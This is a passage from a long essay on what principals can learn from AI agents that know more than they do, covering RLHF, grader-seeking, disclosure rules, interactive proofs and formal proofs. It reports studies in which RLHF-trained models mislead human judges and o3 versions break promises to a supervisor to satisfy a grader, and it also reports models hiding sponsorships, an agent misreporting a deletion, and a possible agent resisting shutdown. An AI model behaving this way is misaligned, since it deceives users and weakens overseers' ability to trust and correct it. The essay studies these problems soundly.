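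The experiment shows that a time limit of a few minutes handicaps people enough for training to exploit, even when nobody intends to deceive them. It does not show how people judge work that they could never do themselves, because people could do this reading task, and readers without a time limit supplied the correct answers. The models were also tiny by today's standards.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. After RLHF, the share of answers with the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common in a test set about marketplace advice. Paltering is especially hard for a principal to detect, because she can check every statement and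 find nothing false.

### Working for the grader

A model can learn to please its judges without knowing they exist, by repeating whatever earned approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether some models also act on beliefs about what the grader will reward. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's output in training. When it rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one trying to satisfy the developers. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make what the grader rewards differ from what the developers want.

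Researchers took versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from earlier and later in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

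| | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the company's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial matters of programming style. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers over the training run. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers without involving a grader. Training that taught another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

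The results come from versions without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied across tasks. They matter because the principal cannot tell from good marks which kind of agent she has. If her grader has a blind spot, an agent that works for the grader has a reason to exploit it, and a more intelligent agent will find it more easily. Testing for this is also hard. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that sided with the user because they recognised the conflict as a test.

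### Overseers who stop paying attention

Wen's judges worked for minutes at a time and had nothing else to do, but people who use AI agents at work have to supervise them while doing their own tasks. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that such supervision weakens the abilities it depends on.

When agents ask users to approve one step after another, the users stop looking closely. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree with a verdict they see before forming their own. Over longer periods they lose practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues review a study in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent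 would do what its plan said. The programmers also assumed that code which passed its tests was correct, an assumption Wen's programming model had learned to exploit.

Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that developers will then use these careless approvals as training data, so that the next model learns from worse judgements than the last one did. Their argument makes a decline in attention likely, but it relies on other people's studies, including self-reports and research on older kinds of automation. Measuring how fast overseers' judgement declines would require an experiment that followed the same people for months and planted errors for them to find.

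### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Poor judgements do less harm if the agent can learn what the judge was trying to reward. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the stronger one for a future system more capable than people. As *DC-W2S* (2026) summarises the result, the stronger model can outperform the weak one that taught it.

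One explanation is that the strong model already learned the relevant concepts in its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this explanation mathematically.

Whether this works should depend on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose she marks 1,000 proofs as correct or incorrect and gets 200 of them wrong. If her mistakes are random, "the proof is correct" still fits 800 labels, probably better than any other simple rule, and a student that learns this rule will be right more often than she is. But suppose she made all 200 mistakes by approving proofs with a flaw in a step she could not follow. Then "she would find this convincing" fits all 1,000 labels, and a student that learns that rule will repeat her mistakes. People's mistakes seem to be at least partly systematic, since otherwise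 Wen's models could not have learned to exploit them.

Later work tries to remove or improve bad labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates when to trust the weak teacher and improves the labels. *DC-W2S* selects the most useful examples from unreliable labels on biological reasoning. These methods need some sign of which labels are wrong, and the teacher's confidence may not provide one. On the reading task, Wen's judges were more likely to approve wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained with RLHF.

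Weak models are also an imperfect substitute for people. Experiments with them can show that a student can surpass its teacher, but their mistakes may differ from those a person makes when faced with a clever but misleading argument.

### Rejecting right work

In the experiments so far, someone had a reliable answer key, but a key may be wrong when the agent is better than the people who wrote it.

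*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each had a definite answer that was easy to check and hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of them for an average of less than $3 each. The one it missed depended partly on a play on the terms of the question.

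Astra's score was lower at first, because several more of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. Chandra and colleagues checked these cases with the experts, who found and corrected subtle errors in their own work. Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. The experts were specialists marking problems they had chosen and solved themselves, so most principals would be in a weaker position. A less careful evaluator would have recorded the answers as mistakes, and a developer who used the original solutions for training would have taught the model to make the experts' errors.

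Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists from the relevant subfields audited six widely used sets of physics questions. For four of the sets, they looked only at questions on which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, as wrong. Across all six, they classified 308 apparent errors:

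| Source of the apparent error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty question or answer key | 194 | 63% |
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| The model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

Some of the grading mistakes were elementary. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. On a set of condensed matter questions, the model's average score rose from 61% to 87% after the physicists corrected the questions and the answer key.

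The audit doesn't show that the model was right in the other 289 cases, because some of the faulty questions were ambiguous and had no single right answer. Most of the graders were also programs, not people. Neither study measured how often people reject an AI system's sound reasoning after reading it, so the evidence on this failure is much weaker than the large numbers make it seem.

Still, errors in answer keys will probably matter more as agents become more accurate. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5% of problems, an agent's mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, and a wrong answer never matches a wrong key. If the agent is right half the time, 52.5% of its answers differ from the key, and only about one in 21 of those is right. If the agent is right 99% of the time, just under 6% of its answers differ from the key, and about five in six of those are right. A principal who treats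 each disagreement as the agent's mistake would then usually be wrong, even though the key is the same.

However, the principal cannot make it a rule to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. That rule would have worked with Astra, but it would have made things worse for Wen's judges, who already trusted the model too much. It would also help an agent that wants to mislead her.

### Right answers to the wrong question

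An agent may do flawless work on a question slightly different from the one the principal asked. Ansari and colleagues noticed this pattern among the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still missed after the corrections. In one, the model had to find three numbers and add them. In all four attempts it correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but reported the sum of their reciprocals, about 0.09, instead of 192. In another, it used a wavelength that the question excluded, but otherwise did the physics correctly.

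Ansari and colleagues call the pattern recurring but do not count how often it happened. They could spot it because they had the right answer to their question. A principal without that answer would see sound physics and might not notice that the last line gave a different quantity from the one she had asked for.

The principal may also have asked a poor question. One of the audited problems, written by experts in the field, asked for the energy of a magnetic system but did not say which of two common conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. An attentive agent could have pointed out the ambiguity. A principal who has never thought of the relevant distinction, like the unaware buyer who asked about quality, will think her question is clear.

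Chandra and colleagues point out that much of a physicist's work is choosing a question, and that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in the process. In their experience, current agents are not good at switching from a problem that is too hard to a simpler, equally interesting one. When asked for new problems, agents also dwell on details that a person might find dull. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot quantify these impressions.

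This failure is hard to measure because the experimenter needs to know what the principal should have asked. Li and Schipper knew this in their experiment because they had designed the product and its hidden feature. A comparable experiment with AI might give people a decision to make, withhold one consideration that matters, and record how often they accept a correct but irrelevant answer.

### Correct results that people do not understand

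Mathematicians now receive correct AI-written proofs that answer the questions they asked, but many are still dissatisfied with them. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

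The declaration's argument resembles the model in which the principal rewards x and forgets y. For generations, mathematicians could use famous problems to measure progress, because solving one was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies can now produce the solution without the rest of this process, and often announce it before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The declaration warns that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions that new ideas need. Even when a computer has checked every step of a proof, mathematicians know only that the theorem is true.

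More than 7,000 people had signed the letter within about a week, but not everyone agreed with it. Gowers explained his decision in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026). The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen writes that an AI system's proof may also take many people to interpret, as human proofs can.

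Nguyen is right that mathematicians relied on proofs they did not fully understand long before AI. But the mathematicians who proved the classification each understood their own part and could answer questions about it. With an AI-written proof, there may at first be nobody who can do this.

Theoretical computer scientists are trying to make sure that somebody can judge AI work in their field. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in the field. The STOC committee worries in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. These people could not explain their results or say what to study next.

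The STOC 2027 *Call for Papers* requires named human authors, allows each of them at most five papers, and asks them to disclose substantial use of AI. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas, the difficulties and why the result matters. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors prepare the slides with AI, but one of them has to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

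The rules have not kept submissions down. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years and slightly more than the committee had expected. Journal editors are also receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American.

A correct proof used to show both that the result was true and that its author understood it. The video checks the author's understanding separately. She doesn't need to have found the proof, but she must have learned enough from the AI system to explain it. This is a sensible demand from a principal who wants understanding as well as answers, but a recording is a weak test of it, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt with a question she hasn't prepared for.

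## What rules would make the agent reveal what the principal cannot ask about?

A principal gains little by ordering an agent to reveal something she has never thought of, because she would not notice if he disobeyed. But she may be able to give him an incentive to tell her, or the law may punish him if someone later discovers his silence.

### Promising to keep the old contract

In the example of the investor who has never thought of exchange rates, the broker keeps quiet about them to protect his income. Piermont suggests that the investor promise to keep asset B, which she would choose without the broker's help, unless he agrees to replace it. The broker then cannot lose by explaining exchange rates, and she has to look for a contract he will accept.

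| Contract | Investor | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| B at either rate | 3 | 2 |
| A if the rate is favourable, B if not | 5 | 1 |
| C if the rate is favourable, B if not | 4 | 3 |
| A if the rate is favourable, C if not | 2 | 2 |

She would like the contract that pays her 5, but he would refuse it. So she proposes C at the favourable rate and B at the unfavourable one, and both of them gain. This costs her much less than paying him a share of her earnings, which would have had to exceed one half. (The March 2024 version of Piermont's paper prints "A, then C" as the compromise. That appears to be a slip, since by the paper's own payoffs it would leave her with 2.)

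Piermont calls the general procedure iterated revelation:

1. The principal proposes a contract that she can already describe. This is the default.
2. The agent reveals something new or stops. If he stops, the default takes effect.
3. She proposes another contract, which may use what he has just revealed. If he accepts, it becomes the new default and they return to step 2. If he refuses, the old default takes effect and the procedure ends.

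The principal can explain all of this in advance without describing anything she has not thought of. But she must know what the agent will accept. If the investor proposed the contract that pays her 5, the broker would refuse, and she would be left with B.

A later version of the paper, summarised in Purdue University's *Economics seminar series with Evan Piermont*, uses a shortlist instead of a veto. The principal adds options to the list in each round, and the agent picks one when he has nothing more to reveal. The investor would first list B, then add the compromise after hearing about exchange rates. The broker would pick the compromise because it pays him 3 instead of 2.

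### Why the agent reveals things slowly

Now suppose the investor has never heard of asset B either. On her own she would choose A, which earns her 2 and the broker nothing. He can tell her about B, about exchange rates, or about both.

| What the broker does | Investor | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Reveals everything at once | 5 | 1 |
| Reveals B and stops | 3 | 2 |
| Reveals B, waits until it is the default, then explains exchange rates | 4 | 3 |

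The agent does best to reveal B first. Once the principal has made B the default, she has to leave him at least 2, so she can no longer get the contract that pays her 5. His delay reduces her payoff by 1.

She cannot avoid this cost by allowing only one round, because he would then reveal B, keep quiet about exchange rates, and leave her with 3. Insisting on hearing everything at once would not work either, because she cannot tell whether he is holding something back. More rounds help her here, but in Auster and Pavoni's model a chance to propose more machines later could leave the owner worse off.

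### What the procedure can and cannot achieve

Piermont proves that iterated revelation can achieve anything that any other rule based on voluntary disclosure can. If a rule left the agent worse off for revealing that he knew about exchange rates, he would pretend not to know. Any rule that gets him to reveal everything must therefore ensure that he never loses by doing so, and the promise about the default ensures this.

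Piermont also takes the theorem to show that a principal who cannot make a credible promise cannot be sure of learning everything. He doubts, for example, that a politician redrafting a bill could credibly give a scientific adviser a veto. The politician may still learn a good deal if the adviser happens to share her goals.

Even a credible promise may not be enough if the agent has nothing to gain. Suppose he knows of an option that would be worth 1 more to the principal and nothing more to him. He has no reason to either hide or mention it. To be certain that he will speak up, she must ensure that he gains strictly from every revelation that changes the contract.

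The principal gambles when she chooses the default. In the first example, the investor could start with A instead of B. The broker would then get nothing by default, so he would explain exchange rates and accept the contract that pays her 5 and him 1. But if he had nothing to reveal, she would have to keep A and earn 2 instead of 3. Starting with A earns her more on average only if the chance that he knows about something like exchange rates is above one half, and she can hardly estimate the chance of something she has never thought of.

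Piermont shows that a principal who wants the best result in the worst case should, rather than gamble in this way, propose in each round the contract that is best for her among those the agent will accept, as if he had nothing more to reveal. Piermont also shows that she can't do better under any other rule that gets everyone to speak, never leaves her worse off than she would be alone, and always ends in an efficient contract, meaning one that nobody could improve for one side without hurting the other.

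These results assume that the agent can describe everything the principal can. Suppose instead that each knows an option the other does not, and that both get nothing if neither option is available. The principal's option would give the principal 1 and the agent 2, while the agent's option would give the principal 2 and the agent 1. If both reveal their options and the rule selects the principal's, the principal would have done better to keep quiet, so that only the agent's option was available. If the rule selects the agent's, the agent would have done better to keep quiet for the same reason. So no rule can always get both to reveal their options and also choose efficiently.

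### When the news changes the value of the default

Piermont also assumes that new ideas do not change the value of old options. For example, B still earns the investor 3 on average after she learns about exchange rates. Piermont acknowledges that this assumption excludes ideas that upend what the principal already understands.

The buyer in Li and Schipper's experiment could face such an idea. Once she knew that the quality was 2, she expected two units to be worth 16 to her, but with version a they were worth only 8. If she had promised to buy two units unless the seller agreed to a change, he could safely tell her about version a. She would then want to buy one unit, worth 14 to her, but he would refuse because his income would fall from $8 to $4, so she would still get 8. If her payoffs are in dollars too, she could pay him $4 to accept the smaller order and keep $10, but this requires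 an agent who wants money.

The promise is more dangerous when the default can do serious harm. If the eleventh-century householder had promised to keep his air conditioner unless the agent agreed otherwise, he would need the agent's consent to remove it even after learning that the refrigerant was poisonous. He could reserve the right to cancel the promise, but an agent who expected him to do so would again have a reason to keep quiet.

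### Rewarding whoever speaks up

A principal who deals with several agents can also pay an agent for raising a possibility she hadn't thought of. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, give the example of a building site near a railway station, where workers may find an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. If a firm tells the principal "there may or may not be a bomb", she learns nothing about whether there is one, because the statement is true of every site. But if she had never thought of bombs, she can now ask every firm what dealing with one would cost.

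Firms may have good reason not to mention such things. In the auction with cost items a, b and c, the first firm would need 80 for all three: 23 for a, 41 for b and 16 for c. The second firm had thought only of b, at 38, and c, at 29. Suppose it would need 20 for a, or 87 in total. If both firms bid on all three items and the winner receives the second-lowest bid, the first firm wins and the buyer pays 87. But if the second firm hides item c, the bids cover only a and b, and it wins with 58 against the first firm's 64. The buyer pays it 64. It can then bring up item c when she can no longer turn to another firm, and charge her 40 for it. She pays 104 in total, and the second firm makes a profit of 17 after its costs of 87.

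In *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, Herweg and Schmidt (2020) study a similar problem, in which sellers notice flaws in a buyer's design. If the buyer awards the contract on price alone, each seller prefers to conceal a flaw until he has the contract and can renegotiate. They point out that this can lead to large cost overruns.

Pram and Schipper's auction counters this with a bonus. The lowest bidder still wins and receives the second-lowest bid, but the buyer also pays a bonus to a firm if it alone brought up everything on the final list before the others did. The size of the bonus depends on how much the new information could affect the total gain from the project. Neither firm in the example would receive it, because neither had thought of all three items. But each firm is unaware of the item it is missing, so it can expect to earn the bonus by naming everything it knows.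 The method works because a firm can name only items it has thought of, even though it can hide some of them.

Pram and Schipper aim for the largest total gain, which may not give the buyer the lowest price. In a more general version of their method, the other participants pay for the bonus. Someone who suspects the others know more than she does might refuse to take part, for fear of having to reward them. The procurement auction avoids this problem because the buyer pays the bonus.

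In Herweg and Schmidt's method, sellers report flaws in the buyer's design to an independent arbitrator and earn a reward before they compete on price for the corrected design. The buyer has to suspect that her design may have flaws, but she doesn't have to know what they might be. The method depends on every flaw being an "eye-opener", meaning that once somebody points it out, any expert in the industry understands it, knows how to fix it, and can tell what it would cost to fix late. This is plausible for a badly placed drain but much less plausible for a flaw that only a far more intelligent agent can see, because the arbitrator could not tell a real flaw from an invented one.

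### A legal duty to volunteer facts

The principal would not have to pay for information if the law made agents volunteer it, as UK law has required of doctors since *Montgomery*. US courts widely rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law on people who act for others. Kolt explains that it requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows, or should know, if he has reason to think the principal would want them or if they are material to his duties. The agent has to show that he disclosed enough. He also owes the principal a general duty of loyalty, so she does not have to foresee and forbid every way he might take advantage of her.

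If a court can enforce it, this rule is better than iterated revelation for a principal who does not know what to ask. The investor would get 5 and the broker 1, because she would not have to offer him anything for speaking. But the rule is hard to enforce. Silence gains the broker 1 and costs the investor 2, so if his only penalty is to compensate her, courts must catch at least half of such omissions to make speaking the better choice for him. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an agent may also have to hand over what he gained, in which case catching one in three would be enough. Even that may be too much to hope for, because the investor would see no reason to sue.

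Kolt doubts that the duty can work the same way for AI agents. A court can ask what a human broker knew or what a competent broker should have known. But how to find out what an AI agent knows, and whether it reports this accurately, is an open scientific question, and there are no settled professional standards for what a competent AI agent should know. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from its long-term memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session, and the agent did not grasp the difference. A duty of honesty would not have helped, because the agent was not trying to deceive anyone.

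It is also hard to penalize an AI agent, because it has no savings, career or freedom to lose. Developers could make it care about money, but Kolt warns that this would create the conflict of interest that the law is meant to control. If they made it care about its freedom, it might resist attempts to shut it down.

A court could instead fine the company behind the agent. Companies care about money and reputation, and they can train their systems to disclose more. But a company may profit from the agent's silence. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 23 language models in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. It can also be hard to prove who is responsible when one company trains the model, another runs it and a third builds the agent around it. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to whoever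 controls the evidence.

Kolt considers a related rule under which an AI agent would be presumed disloyal until it explained how its actions served the user. This would at least discourage the agent from staying silent. But a broker could truthfully explain that B earns more on average than A or C, and still leave out exchange rates.

AI agents can also delegate work to other AI agents. Kolt asks whether these subagents would have to report only to the agent that appointed them or also to the person that agent works for. If they reported only to the agent, a fact could reach that person only if every agent along the chain recognised that it mattered to her.

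### What each rule needs from an AI agent

The rules differ in why the agent would speak and in who has to make them work:

| Rule | Why the agent would speak | Who has to keep their word | Who has to understand the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated revelation | To get a contract it prefers to the default | The principal | The principal |
| Pram and Schipper's auction | To earn the bonus | The buyer | The mediator and the other bidders |
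| Herweg and Schmidt's auction | To earn the reward | The buyer and the arbitrator | The arbitrator |
| Duty to disclose | To avoid a penalty | The court | The court, after the event |

Kolt points out that AI agents do not necessarily care about money, so bonuses and fines may not work on them. This is less of a problem for iterated revelation, which doesn't require payments, only that the agent prefer some contracts to others. But the principal has to know those preferences, and an agent whose aims she does not understand may refuse proposals she expected it to accept. An agent with no preferences of its own has nothing to gain from either disclosing information or withholding it. Developers could reward it for disclosure during training, but the experiments with o3 suggest that it might learn to disclose whatever its grader rewards, which may not be what the user needs to hear.

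The promise is also harder to make credible to an AI system than to a person. A broker can sue an investor who breaks her promise, but an AI agent can't sue the company that runs it, and the company can retrain it or switch it off once it has revealed what it knows. If the agent understands this, it has little reason to rely on the promise unless the company has a record of keeping such promises or an outside body can enforce them.

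A company may also be unwise to make the promise. If it wants to be able to stop an agent at any time, it cannot also guarantee that a contract will run until the agent agrees to change it. It could make "do nothing" the default, so that a refusal by the agent would do no harm. But this is a gamble, like the investor's choice to start with A, because if the agent has nothing to reveal, the company loses what it would have gained from the best contract it could have written by itself.

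Most importantly, someone has to value the revealed information correctly. Suppose the broker tells the investor about a new asset, D, which would pay him 3. He persuades her that it will earn her 8, when it will earn her 1. She makes D the default and ends up with less than the 3 she would have had if he had said nothing. The procedure lets the agent veto a contract he dislikes but does not protect the principal from one she has misjudged.

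Revealing ideas one at a time may help her a little, because she has to grasp only one in each round. But even one idea can be too much to grasp, as it was for most of Li and Schipper's buyers. She would also still need a way to check that each idea was worth what the agent claimed.

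## Can the principal check work she could not have done?

Some AI researchers expect that a principal can usually check an agent's work even if she could not have done it, because judging is often easier than doing. Jan Leike thinks this holds in many fields, including AI safety research (*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, 2022). Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and a team of engineers may need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Help from another AI system can make checking easier still. Leike points out in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people miss many bugs in code, but a programmer who is shown a suspected bug can tell fairly easily whether it is real.

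Paul Christiano has summarised the idea as "verification is easier than generation". John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests this belief accounts for most of the difference between their views of AI, though at least one reader thought Wentworth had described Christiano's position badly. Wentworth argues that if checking were generally easy, delegation would generally work, because the principal could check each result and reject the bad ones. He thinks ordinary purchases show otherwise. If he thoroughly researched an object in his house, he would usually find that it was worse than it could have been, in ways he had not noticed when he bought it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers do not notice.

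Other people replied that it is easy to check whether one can sit on a chair, which is its main property. That is true, but a buyer who has never thought about the chemicals in the glue will not check those. Leike himself calls it an open question how much easier it is to evaluate work than to do it when there is no real-world feedback, for example when someone must judge a program without running it.

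Checking can also be harder than doing. The bank in the derivatives model could easily plant a boobytrap, while its customers had no feasible way to find one. Similarly, anyone can write a program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. But a principal does not need such a method. If the agent gives her a program that stops only when it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, she can reject it and ask for a plainer one. This protects her, but she loses anything that only an obscure program could have done.

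So the hope is justified for some tasks but not others. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* likewise argues that some parts of safety research are easier to evaluate than others. For mathematical questions, computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely what a weak checker can learn from a strong helper.

### Certificates and interactive proofs

Some answers come with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly. For example, checking the factors of an enormous number takes only a split second, as Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024).

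Other answers have no obvious certificate. Suppose the agent says two graphs are the same, meaning that relabelling the points of one produces the other. It can prove this by showing the relabelling. If it says they are different, the principal seems to need to rule out every relabelling, and graphs with only 20 points have about 2.4 billion billion. Faster methods exist, but no known method is fast for all large graphs.

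In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a way for the agent to convince her all the same:

1. The principal secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the agent the result.
3. The agent says which graph she started from.

If the graphs are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a sufficiently capable agent can always tell which one. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the agent can only guess. An agent that falsely claims the graphs are different passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million.

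This is an interactive proof. It works however intelligent the agent is, because the agent lacks information that no amount of reasoning can supply. But the principal must choose at random and keep her choice hidden. If she tends to alternate between the graphs, a clever agent may notice. At the end, she knows that the graphs differ but not where.

A second kind of interactive proof lets her check an enormous sum. Suppose the agent says that (x + 1)(y + 2), added up over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1, comes to 15. She could add 2, 3, 4 and 6 herself, but with 100 variables there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> cases. Instead of adding up every case, she asks the agent for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. An honest agent answers 5x + 5. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 10, which add up to 15.

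If the agent had said 16, it would have had to give her the formula for a different straight line, and two different lines cross at most once. She picks x at random from a million numbers, so the false line almost certainly gives the wrong result there. She then treats that result as the agent's new claim and repeats the procedure for y. Finally, she computes (x + 1)(y + 2) once, at the values she picked, and compares the result with the agent's latest claim. For a similar formula with 100 variables, she needs only 100 rounds, and the chance that she accepts a false total is at most one in 10,000.

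Adi Shamir built on this method in 1990 to prove that two classes of questions, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a checker with limited time can settle by interrogating an agent of unlimited ability, with a negligible chance of being fooled. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. (Here "limited" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question.) These include questions about who can force a win in many board games, on boards of any size, if the game must end within a limited number of moves. A novice could therefore satisfy herself that White has a winning position in such a game, even if she could not find or understand the winning moves.

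The theorem puts no limit on the work the agent must do to convince the principal. A strong chess program may judge correctly that White is winning and still be unable to carry out its part of the proof, which could take far more computation than playing the game well. The theorem also applies only to exact questions whose answers follow from data she already has. It does not cover whether a medicine will have side effects or whether a new law will make people better off.

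### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians used to check proofs only by reading them, which was slow and unreliable. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that after Andrew Wiles announced a proof of the theorem in June 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it. Mathematicians can instead write a proof in a language such as Lean, which spells out every step so that a computer can check it. Rewriting proofs this way used to take people years.

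In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines, so reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 15 months. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents made mistakes. On the last day, one approved a false intermediate statement, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Such mistakes waste time but do not endanger the result, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. Anthropic's team then recompiled everything outside the agents' platform. One independent tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version, and another, a separate reimplementation of Lean's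 core, accepted every step.

Using a second checker is sensible, because a checker is also a program and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a nonsensical proof look valid. The bug was outside Lean's core, and a list of the proof's assumptions would have exposed the trick. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

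Two months later the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that AI agents directed by its staff wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They also found errors in the published work, most of them minor, though 34 needed real attention. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, had to prove one important theorem by a different route because an argument for it was flawed. In this case the machine check was stricter than decades of expert reading.

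In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which people had been trying to prove since 1979. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains it with two formulas for square tables of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but the two formulas still differ only in their signs. The determinant is quick to compute. VP ≠ VNP implies that, over ordinary numbers, no similarly economical sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. (A weak checker can still confirm the value of a permanent with a capable agent's help. The method of checking large sums grew out of exactly this problem.)

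*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. No mathematician had read the whole proof when the company published it, but Lean had checked every step. Anyone who agrees that the formal statement correctly expresses the conjecture can accept the result without following the argument. The Fields medallists complained in their declaration that accepting a result this way is far from understanding it.

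### A mystery that was easy to check

Answers outside pure mathematics can also be hard to find and easy to check. ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures, relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. A fixed procedure derives each curve from a "seed", a string of 160 bits. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. In the best-known story, which was more innocent, an NSA employee had scrambled a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words.

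In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, which solved it in less than 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on the computer's clock.

Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, checked this by writing his own version of the procedure (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*). If the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, for example, the 1,842nd string it produces is the seed of P-256, one of the standard curves.

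The match can hardly be a coincidence. Trying the first 10,000 strings for each of the about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 would cover only about one in 10<sup>36</sup> of all possible seeds. Valsorda could check the answer without knowing how Claude had found it, and without trusting Claude or Anthropic.

The procedure yields about as many valid unpublished seeds as published ones, and Valsorda found no good reason why the NSA skipped the unpublished ones. The check also did not directly address people's worry that the curves had a hidden weakness, so Valsorda had to add an argument of his own. Even if the NSA had picked the second at which to start the generator, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it would have had only about a billion options. The attack critics had described needed about 10<sup>21</sup>.

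### Someone has to state the question

In all these cases, somebody first put the question in a form that a computer could check. A checker can confirm that an answer fits the question as stated, but not that the question captures what the principal wanted to know.

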